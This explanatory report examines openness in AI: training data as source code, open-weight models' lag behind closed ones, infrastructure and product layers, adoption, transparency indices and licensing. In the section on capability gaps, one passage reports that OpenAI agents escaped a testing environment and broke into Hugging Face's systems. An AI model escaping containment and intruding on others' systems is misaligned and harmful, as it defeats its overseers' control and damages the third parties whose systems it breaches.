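She can establish the pattern without the weights, by requesting several thousand letters through the company's ordinary service and counting adjectives. With the weights, she can measure it more precisely by reading off the probability that the model assigns to "brilliant" after a man's name and after a woman's. She can also look for a pattern in the model's internal calculations that tracks gender, suppress it, and see whether the difference between the letters disappears. If it does, she has learned something about how the model produces the bias, and perhaps found a way to reduce it, but she still doesn't know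 where the bias came from.

If the developer released both base and fine-tuned weights, she can compare the two models and narrow the question to one stage of training, even without the training data. The base model won't respond well to a request for a letter, but she can give it the opening line of one and let it continue. If it already uses "brilliant" more often for men, pre-training is a likely source. If only the fine-tuned model does, she should suspect the fine-tuning examples or the raters. Landay says that without the training data a person can only observe a finished system from the outside and guess at its reasons. This is mostly right about where a preference comes from, but it understates what weights can show.

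If the bias is in the base model, the researcher can use the pre-training data to find the reference letters and count their adjectives. The letters might describe men as "brilliant" twice as often as they do women. If the model shows the same ratio, it may simply be reproducing its sources. If its ratio is four to one, something else has amplified the difference. In either case she has found only a correlation, because the model may have learned the pattern from novels and newspaper profiles instead. She would also need the data-processing code, or the cleaned text, to confirm that the letters she counted were still in the data when training began.

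A researcher studying a model's bias can run her test on each checkpoint saved during training and plot when the bias appears. If it rises steadily, it probably reflects many small influences. If it jumps between two checkpoints and she knows the order of the training text, as she would with Pythia, she can look at the text used in training between them.

To show that the data caused the bias, the researcher can resume training twice from a late checkpoint with the developer's own code, once on the original text and once on a copy with the genders swapped in half the passages. If the bias shrinks only in the second run, the data contributed to it. This experiment requires the dataset, the training code and a checkpoint, and ideally a record of the training settings at that point. It takes a fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch. But it tests only the last stretch of the data,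 and a bias that the model learned early on might remain. To rule that out, she would have to train a new model from the beginning, which is affordable for small models but too expensive for most researchers with large ones.

Her answer would also apply only to the model she studied. A finding about a small Pythia model from 2023 is a reason to suspect the same of a commercial model from 2026, but she can't confirm it because the company hasn't released what she would need to check.

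### Is training data source code?

Comparing training to compiling, which makes the data part of the source, fits this example quite well. Only people with the data can investigate directly, and everyone else has to test the trained model.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The same source code normally compiles to the same program, but training with the same data and code produces slightly different weights unless every random choice and hardware quirk is also the same. The data alone is also not enough to recreate the system. According to the preprint, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, working with UNICEF, gave this reason for distinguishing access to training data from access to source code in an openness scheme of October 2023.

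The main reply is that people who modify models start from the weights. A traditional test in free software is which form of a work people prefer to modify. Programmers rarely edit compiled programs because it is tedious, but the weights are the preferred form for many changes to a model. Basdevant and colleagues mention projects that try to maintain models like software, with contributors submitting small updates to the weights and maintainers merging them.

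However, this reply doesn't cover every change. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it used to do well. A common remedy is to mix some of the original data back in, which outsiders can't do without access to it. Removing the influence of particular documents also requires the original data, so the preferred form depends on the modification. The preprint raises, but does not answer, the question of what other components people would need to retrain a model without the original dataset.

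Even people who accept that training data is source code may not want to require its release, because datasets contain other people's work and personal information. Copyright is the most familiar obstacle, since publishing a training set means distributing copies of books, articles and photographs, often without the owners' permission. A developer can publish a list of web addresses instead, but the list becomes less accurate as pages change and disappear.

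Privacy is harder to work around, since medical notes or private messages may identify people even with the names removed. Basdevant and colleagues recommend privacy-preserving approaches for such cases. They also warn against assuming that weights are safer to publish than data. A model can memorise parts of its training data, so a hospital that releases a model's weights but withholds the notes it was trained on may still expose some patients.

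Consent is a separate issue, because people may agree to one use of their data and not to another. In an introduction to Mozilla's survey of open AI, Raffi Krikorian describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Those communities might reasonably object to a rule that classed their model as closed unless they made the recordings public.

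Secrecy about training data and strict requirements to publish it could both hurt competition. If only companies with large legal budgets can license good data, secrecy protects the companies that already have it, and the preprint reports the view that everyone should be able to gather data on a large scale. But a strict publication requirement might limit open developers to text they can lawfully redistribute, while their closed rivals face no such limit.

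Despite these obstacles, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute have published their training data, and Krikorian mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. It is also hard to tell whether a developer's stated obstacle is the true one. A company that says copyright prevents it from publishing may be equally worried about lawsuits over how it got the data, or about helping competitors. The preprint suggests that developers explain why they are withholding something, which would at least give outsiders an explanation to check.

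The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to release the weights and the code. For training data, it requires enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, rather than the data itself. A developer that trained on private medical records can therefore qualify without publishing them, as long as it describes where the records came from and how it selected and processed them.

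*The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024) collected reactions three weeks after the definition came out. Tracy Hinds, who chaired the initiative, defended the definition. She said the organisation had set out to discover the preferred form for modifying an AI system, and had concluded that it was the weights, the training code, the data-processing code "and the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute". Some people wanted more components for transparency and others thought the weights and architecture were enough, but she said neither approach was the best way to promote collaboration. She cared most that developers should have a meaningful right to fork a system, which means taking a copy and developing it independently.

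Hinds's account seems stricter than a requirement for information about the data. A developer that could lawfully publish its data but prefers not to may satisfy a rule that asks only for a good description, even though by her account it has withheld part of the preferred form.

Gall found critics who disagreed about whether the definition of an open model should cover training data. Julien Sobrier of the security company Endor Labs thought a model should count as open only if the whole chain was available, including the training set. Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK but was speaking for herself, objected to including data in the definition at all. She said lawyers have long advised developers to license data and software separately because they are different kinds of property. Sam Johnston, of the AI group Kwaai, feared that a rule nobody could implement would let commercial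 products labeled open crowd out real open source.

The clause is easier to defend when the goal is to modify a model than when it is to study one. Someone modifying a model gets the weights, the code and a good idea of what sort of data to look for. A description might tell the researcher with the reference letters that 3% of the text came from professional networking sites, but she needs the text itself to count the adjectives. It is also hard to check whether the information is good enough to build an equivalent system, because the only sure way is to build one, and hardly anyone can afford to.

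Some advocates of fuller openness accept a similar compromise. The standard that Landay supports at Stanford asks for the training data "or a thoroughly documented, auditable account of it". An auditable account is better than one that is only detailed, since "auditable" implies that someone independent can compare it with the data. A developer could arrange this by letting a trusted auditor run searches on a private dataset and publish the results. The researcher could then ask the auditor to run her adjective count without seeing the letters herself.

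According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, model weights are immediately useful to people who want to avoid depending on one supplier, but weights alone do not give the access needed to use, study, share and modify a system.

Brock suggested defining the components instead of the whole. Mozilla's framework comes close to this, since an assessor using it would record the medical model's dataset as closed and its documentation as detailed.

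### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Access to weights is more useful when the model is good. The best models have generally been closed, and analysts usually express the gap as a time lag, by finding when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, from 3 December 2026. It uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

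This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, so "two months" and "three months" are both correct, but at different dates. Ergo had been out for only two days and was already nearly six months behind when it was released.

Other measures cover different abilities. Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index, on which the best open-weight models released from January to May 2026 trailed by an average of four months, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also has a separate index for attacks on computer systems, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to place GLM-5.3, the successor to the model CAISI tested. The group also tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Mozilla made its own estimate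 using data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks models can complete.

| Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, calculated by Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The same index | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Cyber index, reported by Barry | 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
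| Furniture assembly, Epoch AI | 23 September 2026 | Open-weight models tested | About 7 months |
| Length of tasks, Mozilla | September 2026 | Fitted trend | About 4.4 months |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks, AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| General capabilities index, Epoch AI | 29 May 2026 | Average since January | 4 months |
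| Overall capability, CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Estimates of the lag range from three to eight months, partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on CAISI's general assessment, but on the British institute's short cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier. On the institute's longer simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out dozens of steps by itself, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier. The institute regards the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

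The measured gap between open models and the frontier also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around spring 2026, compares results on 17 tests. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public tests and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Open-weight developers may have trained on published questions, deliberately or not, or may have concentrated on the abilities that popular tests measure. A buyer who relies on public scores will probably overestimate how close an open model will be to the frontier in her own work.

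All these lags are also measured against closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the most capable model in existence is probably longer.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK AISI found that it had narrowed on cyber tasks, from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, it widened from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Estimates of the earlier gap also conflict. The LessWrong analysis finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's method R1 was 130 days behind at launch, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind six months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, which Moonshot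 AI announced in July 2026, significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks.

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Open models' lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks roughly 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open model can. If the closed model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, the open model does so on tasks of about 7 hours. Mozilla also estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models, which would let them catch up in less than a year if both trends continued. That extrapolation is shaky because Epoch AI found that the average lag lengthened over a similar period.

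A lag of several months hardly matters to a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes on its own computers if the open model can already do the job. The choice may then depend on cost. In the British institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The lag matters more to people who always need the most capable model. Interconnects AI, a newsletter that follows open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

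A weaker model that someone can run is occasionally more useful than a stronger one that won't do the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the Columbia Institute of Global Politics, Hugging Face could not fully investigate the intrusion with closed American models, and used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain it.

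The lags in the table apply to people who need only weights. A researcher who also needs the training data has fewer models to choose from, and the best of them can't be closer to the frontier than the best open-weight model. It is probably much further away, since none of the sixteen notable releases that Mozilla reviewed came with even the information about data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. The researcher studying reference letters would therefore have to run her full experiment on something like Pythia or OLMo, and use Kimi or Ergo only for the parts that need just the weights.

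## The infrastructure beneath a model and the product above it

People can use a model's weights only after someone loads them onto a machine and provides a way to send the model text. Basdevant and colleagues add two layers to cover these steps, the infrastructure beneath the model and the product above it.

In Mozilla's framework, the infrastructure layer consists of hardware and software. The hardware is made up of chips, storage and networking equipment. On the software side, a machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch, supplies the mathematical operations that models need, so developers don't have to write them from scratch. Compilers and libraries turn these operations into instructions for a particular chip, and a driver lets the computer control the chip. The product layer includes the interface, system prompt, usage records (or telemetry), output settings and guidelines for how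 people and the model interact.

Openness is harder to define for hardware than for software, because anyone can copy published code, but a chip still has to be manufactured after its design is published. It may matter more who can buy or rent the chip, at what price, and whether other companies' software runs on it. The preprint's appendix explains what people gain from open datasets, code and weights, and includes some infrastructure software, such as DeepSpeed, under code. It has no entries for chips, storage, drivers, output settings or telemetry, so assessors have to decide what would make them open.

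The product layer is also dated. In July 2026 Mozilla said that the "agentic harness", the software that controls what an AI system can see, remember and do, had replaced the model as the most important layer. It reported that changing this software can affect performance more than switching models. The 2024 preprint mentions in passing that a search product might need an "orchestration layer", but its diagram doesn't include one. An assessor of an agent that works for hours with a company's files should probably ask about the harness before any other part of the product.

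### One question, from the screen to the chip and back

Suppose a tenants' charity runs a chatbot on an open-weight model, and a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit over a carpet stain. The web page sends her question to the charity's server, where a program may first check a cache of earlier answers. If another tenant has asked nearly the same question, the program may return the stored answer without running the model.

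Otherwise the program assembles the text for the model. It starts with the system prompt, which might tell the model to discuss only housing and to recommend a lawyer for large sums. It then searches the charity's handbook and adds a few passages about deposits, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The tenant's question goes at the end. A moderation filter may also check the question before it reaches the model.

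The charity can't afford its own machines, so it pays a hosting company to run the model. The host's server, which may use open source software such as vLLM, splits the text into tokens and processes it alongside other customers' requests. The machine-learning framework breaks the model's work into a long series of multiplications, which compilers and libraries translate for the chip. On an Nvidia chip, this normally involves CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its chips. Nvidia also keeps the chip's detailed design secret.

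The calculation produces a score for every token that could come next, and the output settings determine how the server chooses among them. One setting, the temperature T, makes each token's probability proportional to e^(score/T). If "yes" scores 2, "perhaps" scores 1 and there are no other candidates, the server picks "yes" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the tenant more likely to read a flat "yes", even though the weights stay the same. The server repeats this process for each token, then returns the answer. The charity, the host or both may log the conversation.

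Anyone can download this model's weights, and the server software and the framework may also be open. But if the tenant gets bad advice, the cause could easily be the system prompt, the handbook passages or an old cached answer, none of which she can see. A researcher who downloads the weights and asks the same question may get a different answer and not know why.

Different organisations would have to open the closed parts. The charity could publish its system prompt immediately. Only the host can disclose its settings and what it logs, and only Nvidia can release CUDA's source code. A description of the product as "partly closed" would be more useful if it also named who was keeping each part closed, but the framework doesn't require this.

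### A chatbot assembled from open parts

Current AI, the nonprofit that Ayah Bdeir now runs, is trying to build an easy-to-use chatbot entirely from open source components, as described in AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public*. The first result was Alpha Chat, which contributors built in seven weeks on Apertus, Switzerland's fully open national model. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, users can open a view that displays each tool as the chatbot uses it, and can delete all their data with one click. The tenant would have found this view more helpful than a list of published files, because it would have shown her what happened to her own question.

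She would still have to trust whoever ran the service. EPFL, the Lausanne university that helped develop Apertus, points out that Current AI and its partners, not EPFL, operate Alpha Chat and manage its user data. People can read published code to see how a delete button should work, but they can't tell from it whether the operator is running that code or whether another copy of the log exists.

The computing beneath Apertus is partly public. *Apertus 1.5*, by Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke, says that the latest version was trained on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. A separate organisation, Public AI, offers free public access to the model. Its *With love, from Switzerland* reports that it set aside more than 115,000 GPU-hours for Apertus in the month the model launched. (A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most AI models.) That is about 160 GPUs running day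 and night for a month, which Public AI compares to the consumer computing of a city the size of Geneva. Public AI lists its partners as public computing centres in Switzerland and Australia, several smaller companies, and Amazon Web Services. Even a model with nothing withheld may therefore run partly on machines owned by one of the largest technology companies.

### Mapping the open stack

Current AI has also used the framework's breakdown to survey which open parts exist and where builders are still needed. Its Open Source AI Gap Map, released around the start of July 2026, grades openness, capability and adoption separately, so a project can rate as fully open even if few people use it. The research digest beSpacific quotes Current AI as saying that the map's categories come "directly" from the 2024 Columbia Convening. Outsiders can check the work because Current AI released the underlying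 data under a permissive licence, as Willison (2026) notes with approval in *Open Source AI Gap Map*.

The first version of the map describes 421 products in detail: 266 software tools and libraries, 85 models, 50 datasets and only 20 hardware projects, or less than 5% of the total. Open hardware is probably scarce, but the count also reflects where Current AI looked. It found projects through experts at the Columbia Convening, the Model Openness Framework and Hugging Face, none of which is an obvious source of hardware projects. The map deliberately leaves out closed products, so it can't show how far open products trail their closed counterparts.

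### Why fewer open models reach production

In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that half of them used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones. More developers used open models than closed ones, but those who used open models were less likely to have them in production (running in a product for real users).

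| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Users who have reached a pilot | 60% | 65% |
| Users who have reached production | 51% | 63% |
| The same, at businesses with 2–50 employees | 53–57% | 54% |
| The same, at businesses with more than 1,000 employees | 53–57% | 73% |

The last two rows cover only the 954 professional developers in the sample. SlashData gives the rate for open models as a range across company sizes.

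The 12-point gap is too large to be a sampling accident, but it shrinks to about 5 points across everyone surveyed, because more developers use open models than closed ones. About 40% of all respondents had an open model in production (51% of the 79% who use them), compared with about 45% for closed models. Some of the difference may come from people who download a free model to experiment and never planned to launch anything. The gap almost disappears among small businesses but is 16 to 20 points at large companies.

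SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do better with open models, as they do with closed ones. It concludes that open models need hosting, upgrade paths and better tools. That may be right, but large companies also buy assurances. Mozilla notes that closed providers include security audits, compliance with American health privacy rules and promises not to retain data. A bank that requires these from every supplier won't get them by downloading model weights, even with better deployment tools.

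Mozilla also asked about difficulties, and 27% of 1,411 respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and updates, 23% the complexity of deployment, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. In a comparison based on 1,410 responses, developers who had given up on open models named cost and compliance about as often as those still using them, but were more likely to name operational problems.

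Mozilla calls this a tooling problem, not a budget problem, which slightly oversimplifies because cost is the most common complaint. Cost doesn't seem to be why developers abandon open models, but it could still keep some of them at the pilot stage. Mozilla also says that developers in every region name the same obstacles, though its table shows large differences. In East Asia outside Greater China, 11% named deployment complexity, compared with 30% in South America. Security was a concern for 18% in Greater China and 39% in South Asia.

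Deployment bothered developers least in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, the two regions with the highest share of developers using open models (89% each). The survey can't show whether better local hosting encouraged adoption there or wide adoption taught more people how to deploy.

OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) likewise attributes slow adoption to production readiness and outside conditions rather than capability. OpenUK and Mozilla both promote open source, so both have an interest in finding the models themselves good enough. But developers could easily have ticked poor performance as a complaint, and few did. The survey is decent evidence that people who try open models have trouble with the layers around them, but weaker evidence about people who looked at the models' scores and never tried them.

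### The objection that power stays where it was

A company that solves all of these problems and launches a product on an open model still needs chips to run the model and a way to reach customers. *Open (For Business)* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2023) argues that open models leave power with the companies that own both. A later version, published in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, criticises claims about openness for overlooking how concentrated the industry is, and warns that powerful companies are using such claims to shape policy.

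The argument starts with training, which only a few organisations can afford. Others can build on what those organisations release, but they need computing power, which they usually rent from a large cloud company. If the resulting product succeeds, the cloud company earns more. The product also has to compete with AI features that Google or Microsoft can put in front of people who already use their search engine or office software. These conditions would remain even if every component of the model were open.

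*If open source is to win, it must go public* adds that outsiders' tools, tests and training techniques often benefit the large companies that make closed models. It also identifies a disadvantage for open models in the product layer. A company with a popular closed chatbot can study millions of conversations to improve the next version. When thousands of organisations each run their own copy of an open model, the records of its use are scattered among them, and the developer may see none. These records, or telemetry, may be one of the hardest things for a new competitor to obtain, though they look like a minor entry in the framework's diagram.

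Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge that adapting large models can require heavy spending on GPUs, so openness doesn't necessarily solve the problem of concentrated access and influence. Their framework lists the infrastructure, but assessors record only how openly each part is available, with no place to note that one company supplies most of the chips.

Some evidence supports the objection. In late May 2025, people were downloading Meta's Llama 3.1-8B from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, even though the nonprofits behind Pythia and OLMo had released far more of their models' components. *If open source is to win, it must go public* cites these figures to show that well-funded companies trained the strongest and most popular open models.

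Mozilla also reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about twelve times as much per unit of use as open ones. Mozilla regards this as a failure to reward the people who make open models. The figures could also mean that customers are getting a bargain, which is what competition is supposed to achieve. Both can be true, but the bargain won't last if nobody can afford to train new models.

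### Cheaper use and public computers

One reply is that computing power matters less as it gets cheaper. Mozilla estimates that the price of using the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, halving every seven or eight months. People can also avoid the cloud. On the index Mozilla uses, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single GPU scores 23 points below. These gaps are significant, but many small companies could accept them.

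Prices can also rise, as they did on 16 August 2026, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its charges for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Open weights offer some protection because any host with suitable machines can offer the same model for less, whereas only Anthropic can set the terms for a Claude model. This protection depends on the supply of machines. Cheaper models may also strengthen the companies that supply the infrastructure. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in July that cheaper open models increase demand for chips and data centres, according to the newsletter This Week in NLP. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his remark is relevant because he expects to gain from that demand.

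Another reply is that governments should supply the missing layers. *If open source is to win, it must go public* calls weights without the means to run them "inert", and argues for public funding to run and adapt models as well as train them. To people who say commercial hosting already works, it replies that hosts can change their terms and companies such as Meta can stop releasing models. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, wants public computing, trained staff and at least one fully open model near the frontier. It also proposes judging projects by a "gradient of publicness" that takes account of who governs them, which Mozilla's framework doesn't do.

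Alps and the free service for Apertus show that public computing can work on a modest scale. Whether it can match the largest companies is much less certain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, reports that Current AI has commitments of $400 million, and EPFL gives its goal as $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's backers include Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Supporters of public computing acknowledge that if taxpayers make open models cheaper to run, Meta and other companies that build on them will benefit too. A government that builds a data centre decides who can use it, but still buys the chips from the same few suppliers.

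Competition seems strongest in selling access to models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Google had ranked first by number of requests for 51 weeks before DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. That month, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Mozilla cautions that these numbers cover only requests sent through OpenRouter. Its customers are presumably more inclined than most to compare models. Still, a Chinese company overtook Google, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that openness changes nothing.

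Building the software around models also looks fairly competitive. OpenUK finds that companies make most of the models, while individuals and collaborative communities develop agent software and infrastructure on GitHub. It is less clear how competitive distribution will be. On 19 August the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, so a larger business will own the channel where open models had done so well.

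Competition appears much weaker in training large models, where the successful newcomers have also been well funded, and weakest in chips. Widder and her co-authors are right about those layers, but they underrate what customers gain from being able to take the same model to another host. If DeepSeek's customers leave for a cheaper host, DeepSeek loses their business, but chipmakers probably don't lose sales.

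## Documentation and licences

Licensing and documentation are two of the attributes in Mozilla's framework. Customers can move an open-weight model to a cheaper host only if the licence allows that host to offer it. They also need developers to describe their models in order to choose sensibly between them.

### What an auditor can learn from each document

Suppose a school district wants software that comments on pupils' essays, and asks an auditor to check the model behind it. She might start with the data sheet, which describes a dataset's contents, origins and preparation. From it she could learn how much of the text is in English, where the developer got it, and whether children or people still learning the language wrote any of it. Basdevant and colleagues also count the instructions given to human labellers as data documentation. If the labellers were told to mark down informal grammar,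 she has a reason to test the model on essays in dialect.

A model card describes the finished model, including its design, its intended uses and the uses its developer advises against. The auditor would look for warnings against using the model with children or for marking. A district that ignored a clear warning would have trouble blaming the developer.

An evaluation protocol sets out the tests, prompts, settings and metrics behind the developer's scores. She can use it to repeat the tests and check whether any of them involved feedback on writing, since a high score in programming would be little evidence of how well the model handles essays.

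Computing disclosures cover the hardware, time and energy used to train a model, and what the model needs to run. A district considering the model can use them to estimate carbon emissions and judge whether it could run the model on its own machines. Regulators need them too, because the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify the most capable models.

Impact assessments and red-teaming reports (accounts of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) show which harms the developer considered and what testers found. Basdevant and colleagues question how well these can work for an open general-purpose model, since the developer may not know who will use it. This developer may never have considered twelve-year-olds, so the district would have to assess that use itself.

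The developer usually writes all of these documents. An auditor who has the weights can check a test score, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but without the training data she has to take most of the data sheet on trust. In Mozilla's developer survey, 17% of respondents named insufficient documentation or learning resources as a difficulty, and the same share complained about the models' performance.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

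A group of academics, mostly at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, has scored developers' disclosures since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition, from December 2025. It scores each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, worth a point each: 34 on what went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it discloses the model's system prompt.

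The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own transparency reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public information, partly with an AI agent whose findings people then reviewed.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups:

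| Group | Open-weight flagship | Closed flagship | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | AI21 Labs, IBM | Writer | 78 |
| Middle | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 36 |
| Bottom | None | Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 15 |

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model used for each score. Mistral counts as closed because the team scored Mistral Medium 3, although the company releases the weights of other models.

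Based on the published figures, the five open-weight developers score about 50 on average and the eight closed ones about 35. IBM accounts for most of the difference; without it, the open-weight average would be about 39. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it.

Writer, which sells AI to businesses, shows that a closed model can be well documented. Judging by its group's average, it scored in the low seventies, more than twice the scores of DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26), whose models anyone can download. The gap is possible because releasing the weights earns only one point, while most of the other points depend on the developer answering questions. The school district's auditor could probably learn more from Writer's documents than from DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's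 model is the only one of the two whose internals she could study.

A company's customers may affect how much it discloses more than its release strategy does. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. One possible reason is that business customers are more likely to ask for this information.

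The overall average fell from 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues treat the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. Part of it is probably due to a harder test, because they rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. Also, 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

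EleutherAI objected that scoring in the first edition could turn transparency into a goal in itself, rather than a means to ends such as accountability. A total score can also hide information that an auditor needs. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so even IBM's score of 95 is little help to someone who suspects that a model memorised the answers.

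### Why data, code and weights may need different licences

A licence matters because copyright law reserves many uses of a work for its owner. Licensing is simplest for code, which programmers write and own, and software licences cover what they care about, such as modified copies and patents. But a dataset may contain works by thousands of other people. Whoever compiled it can license the selection and arrangement, but usually not the novels and photographs inside.

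Weights are harder to classify because a training program produces them, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them. Basdevant and colleagues treat the architecture as code and the weights as data, and warn that open source software licences may not suit the weights. They recommend approved open source licences for code and open content licences for data, such as the Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework requires a similar choice of licences.

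Basdevant and colleagues cite research showing that more than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were "unspecified". Uploaders also often attached terms that differed from the original author's.

### What a start-up may do

The table compares how four kinds of licence would affect a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model to assess insurance claims and sell the result to insurers. The second column describes Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which were written for AI and allow commercial use but forbid a list of harmful uses.

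| | Apache 2.0 (permissive) | RAIL (use restrictions) | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) | Meta's Llama licence (custom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model and sell the product | Yes | Yes, unless the use is on the forbidden list | No | Yes, within Meta's use policy |
| Host the model for paying customers | Yes | Yes, normally passing on the restrictions | No | Yes, within Meta's use policy |
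| Main duty | Keep notices and mark changes | Obey the restrictions | Credit the maker and avoid commercial use | Obey the use policy |
| Limits on size or location | None | Usually none | None | Very large companies need permission; EU companies have no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models |

Apache 2.0 is the easiest of these licences for the start-up, although insurance and discrimination law still apply. Under a non-commercial licence, the start-up would have to negotiate separate terms before selling anything.

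Among other use restrictions, the licence that DeepSeek attached to some of its models forbids military use and "fully automated decision making that adversely impacts an individual's legal rights", according to an Open Source Initiative study of licences. The start-up could probably have the model draft decisions for an employee to approve. If its software refused claims by itself, it would probably break the licence, even where the law allowed this.

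Company licences vary a lot. Meta requires permission from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model, while one of Alibaba's Qwen licences sets the limit at 100 million. These limits don't affect start-ups, but a clause on Llama 4 can, because it excludes companies based in the European Union. The licence for xAI's Grok 2 forbids using the model's output to train other general-purpose models, and xAI can revoke the licence.

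Some of these licences also incorporate an acceptable use policy on the company's website. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), Gabriel Toscano of Duke University warns that such policies can change. The start-up might comply when it downloads the model but find a year later that the company has changed the rules.

### Licences on Hugging Face

Toscano collected data on 20,069 Hugging Face models whose name or description included the word "open". Of these, 58% had no recorded licence, 23% used Apache 2.0, and 5% used MIT, another permissive licence. About 3% used Creative Commons attribution licences, which Creative Commons advises against for software because they don't cover how to distribute source code.

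Toscano acknowledges that the sample is noisy. He says it covers about a tenth of the site, but other researchers had counted at least 1.6 million models by then, which would make the share closer to 1%.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) gives very different shares, with open source licences on 61.5% of models and RAIL on 12.1%. These percentages seem to leave out models with no licence. Without such models, Apache and MIT together would account for about 69% in Toscano's figures, so the two studies roughly agree. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) also finds a substantial share of RAIL licences on Hugging Face, and a wider mix of licences than on GitHub. Tools that check whether software licences are compatible may therefore miss conflicts between models.

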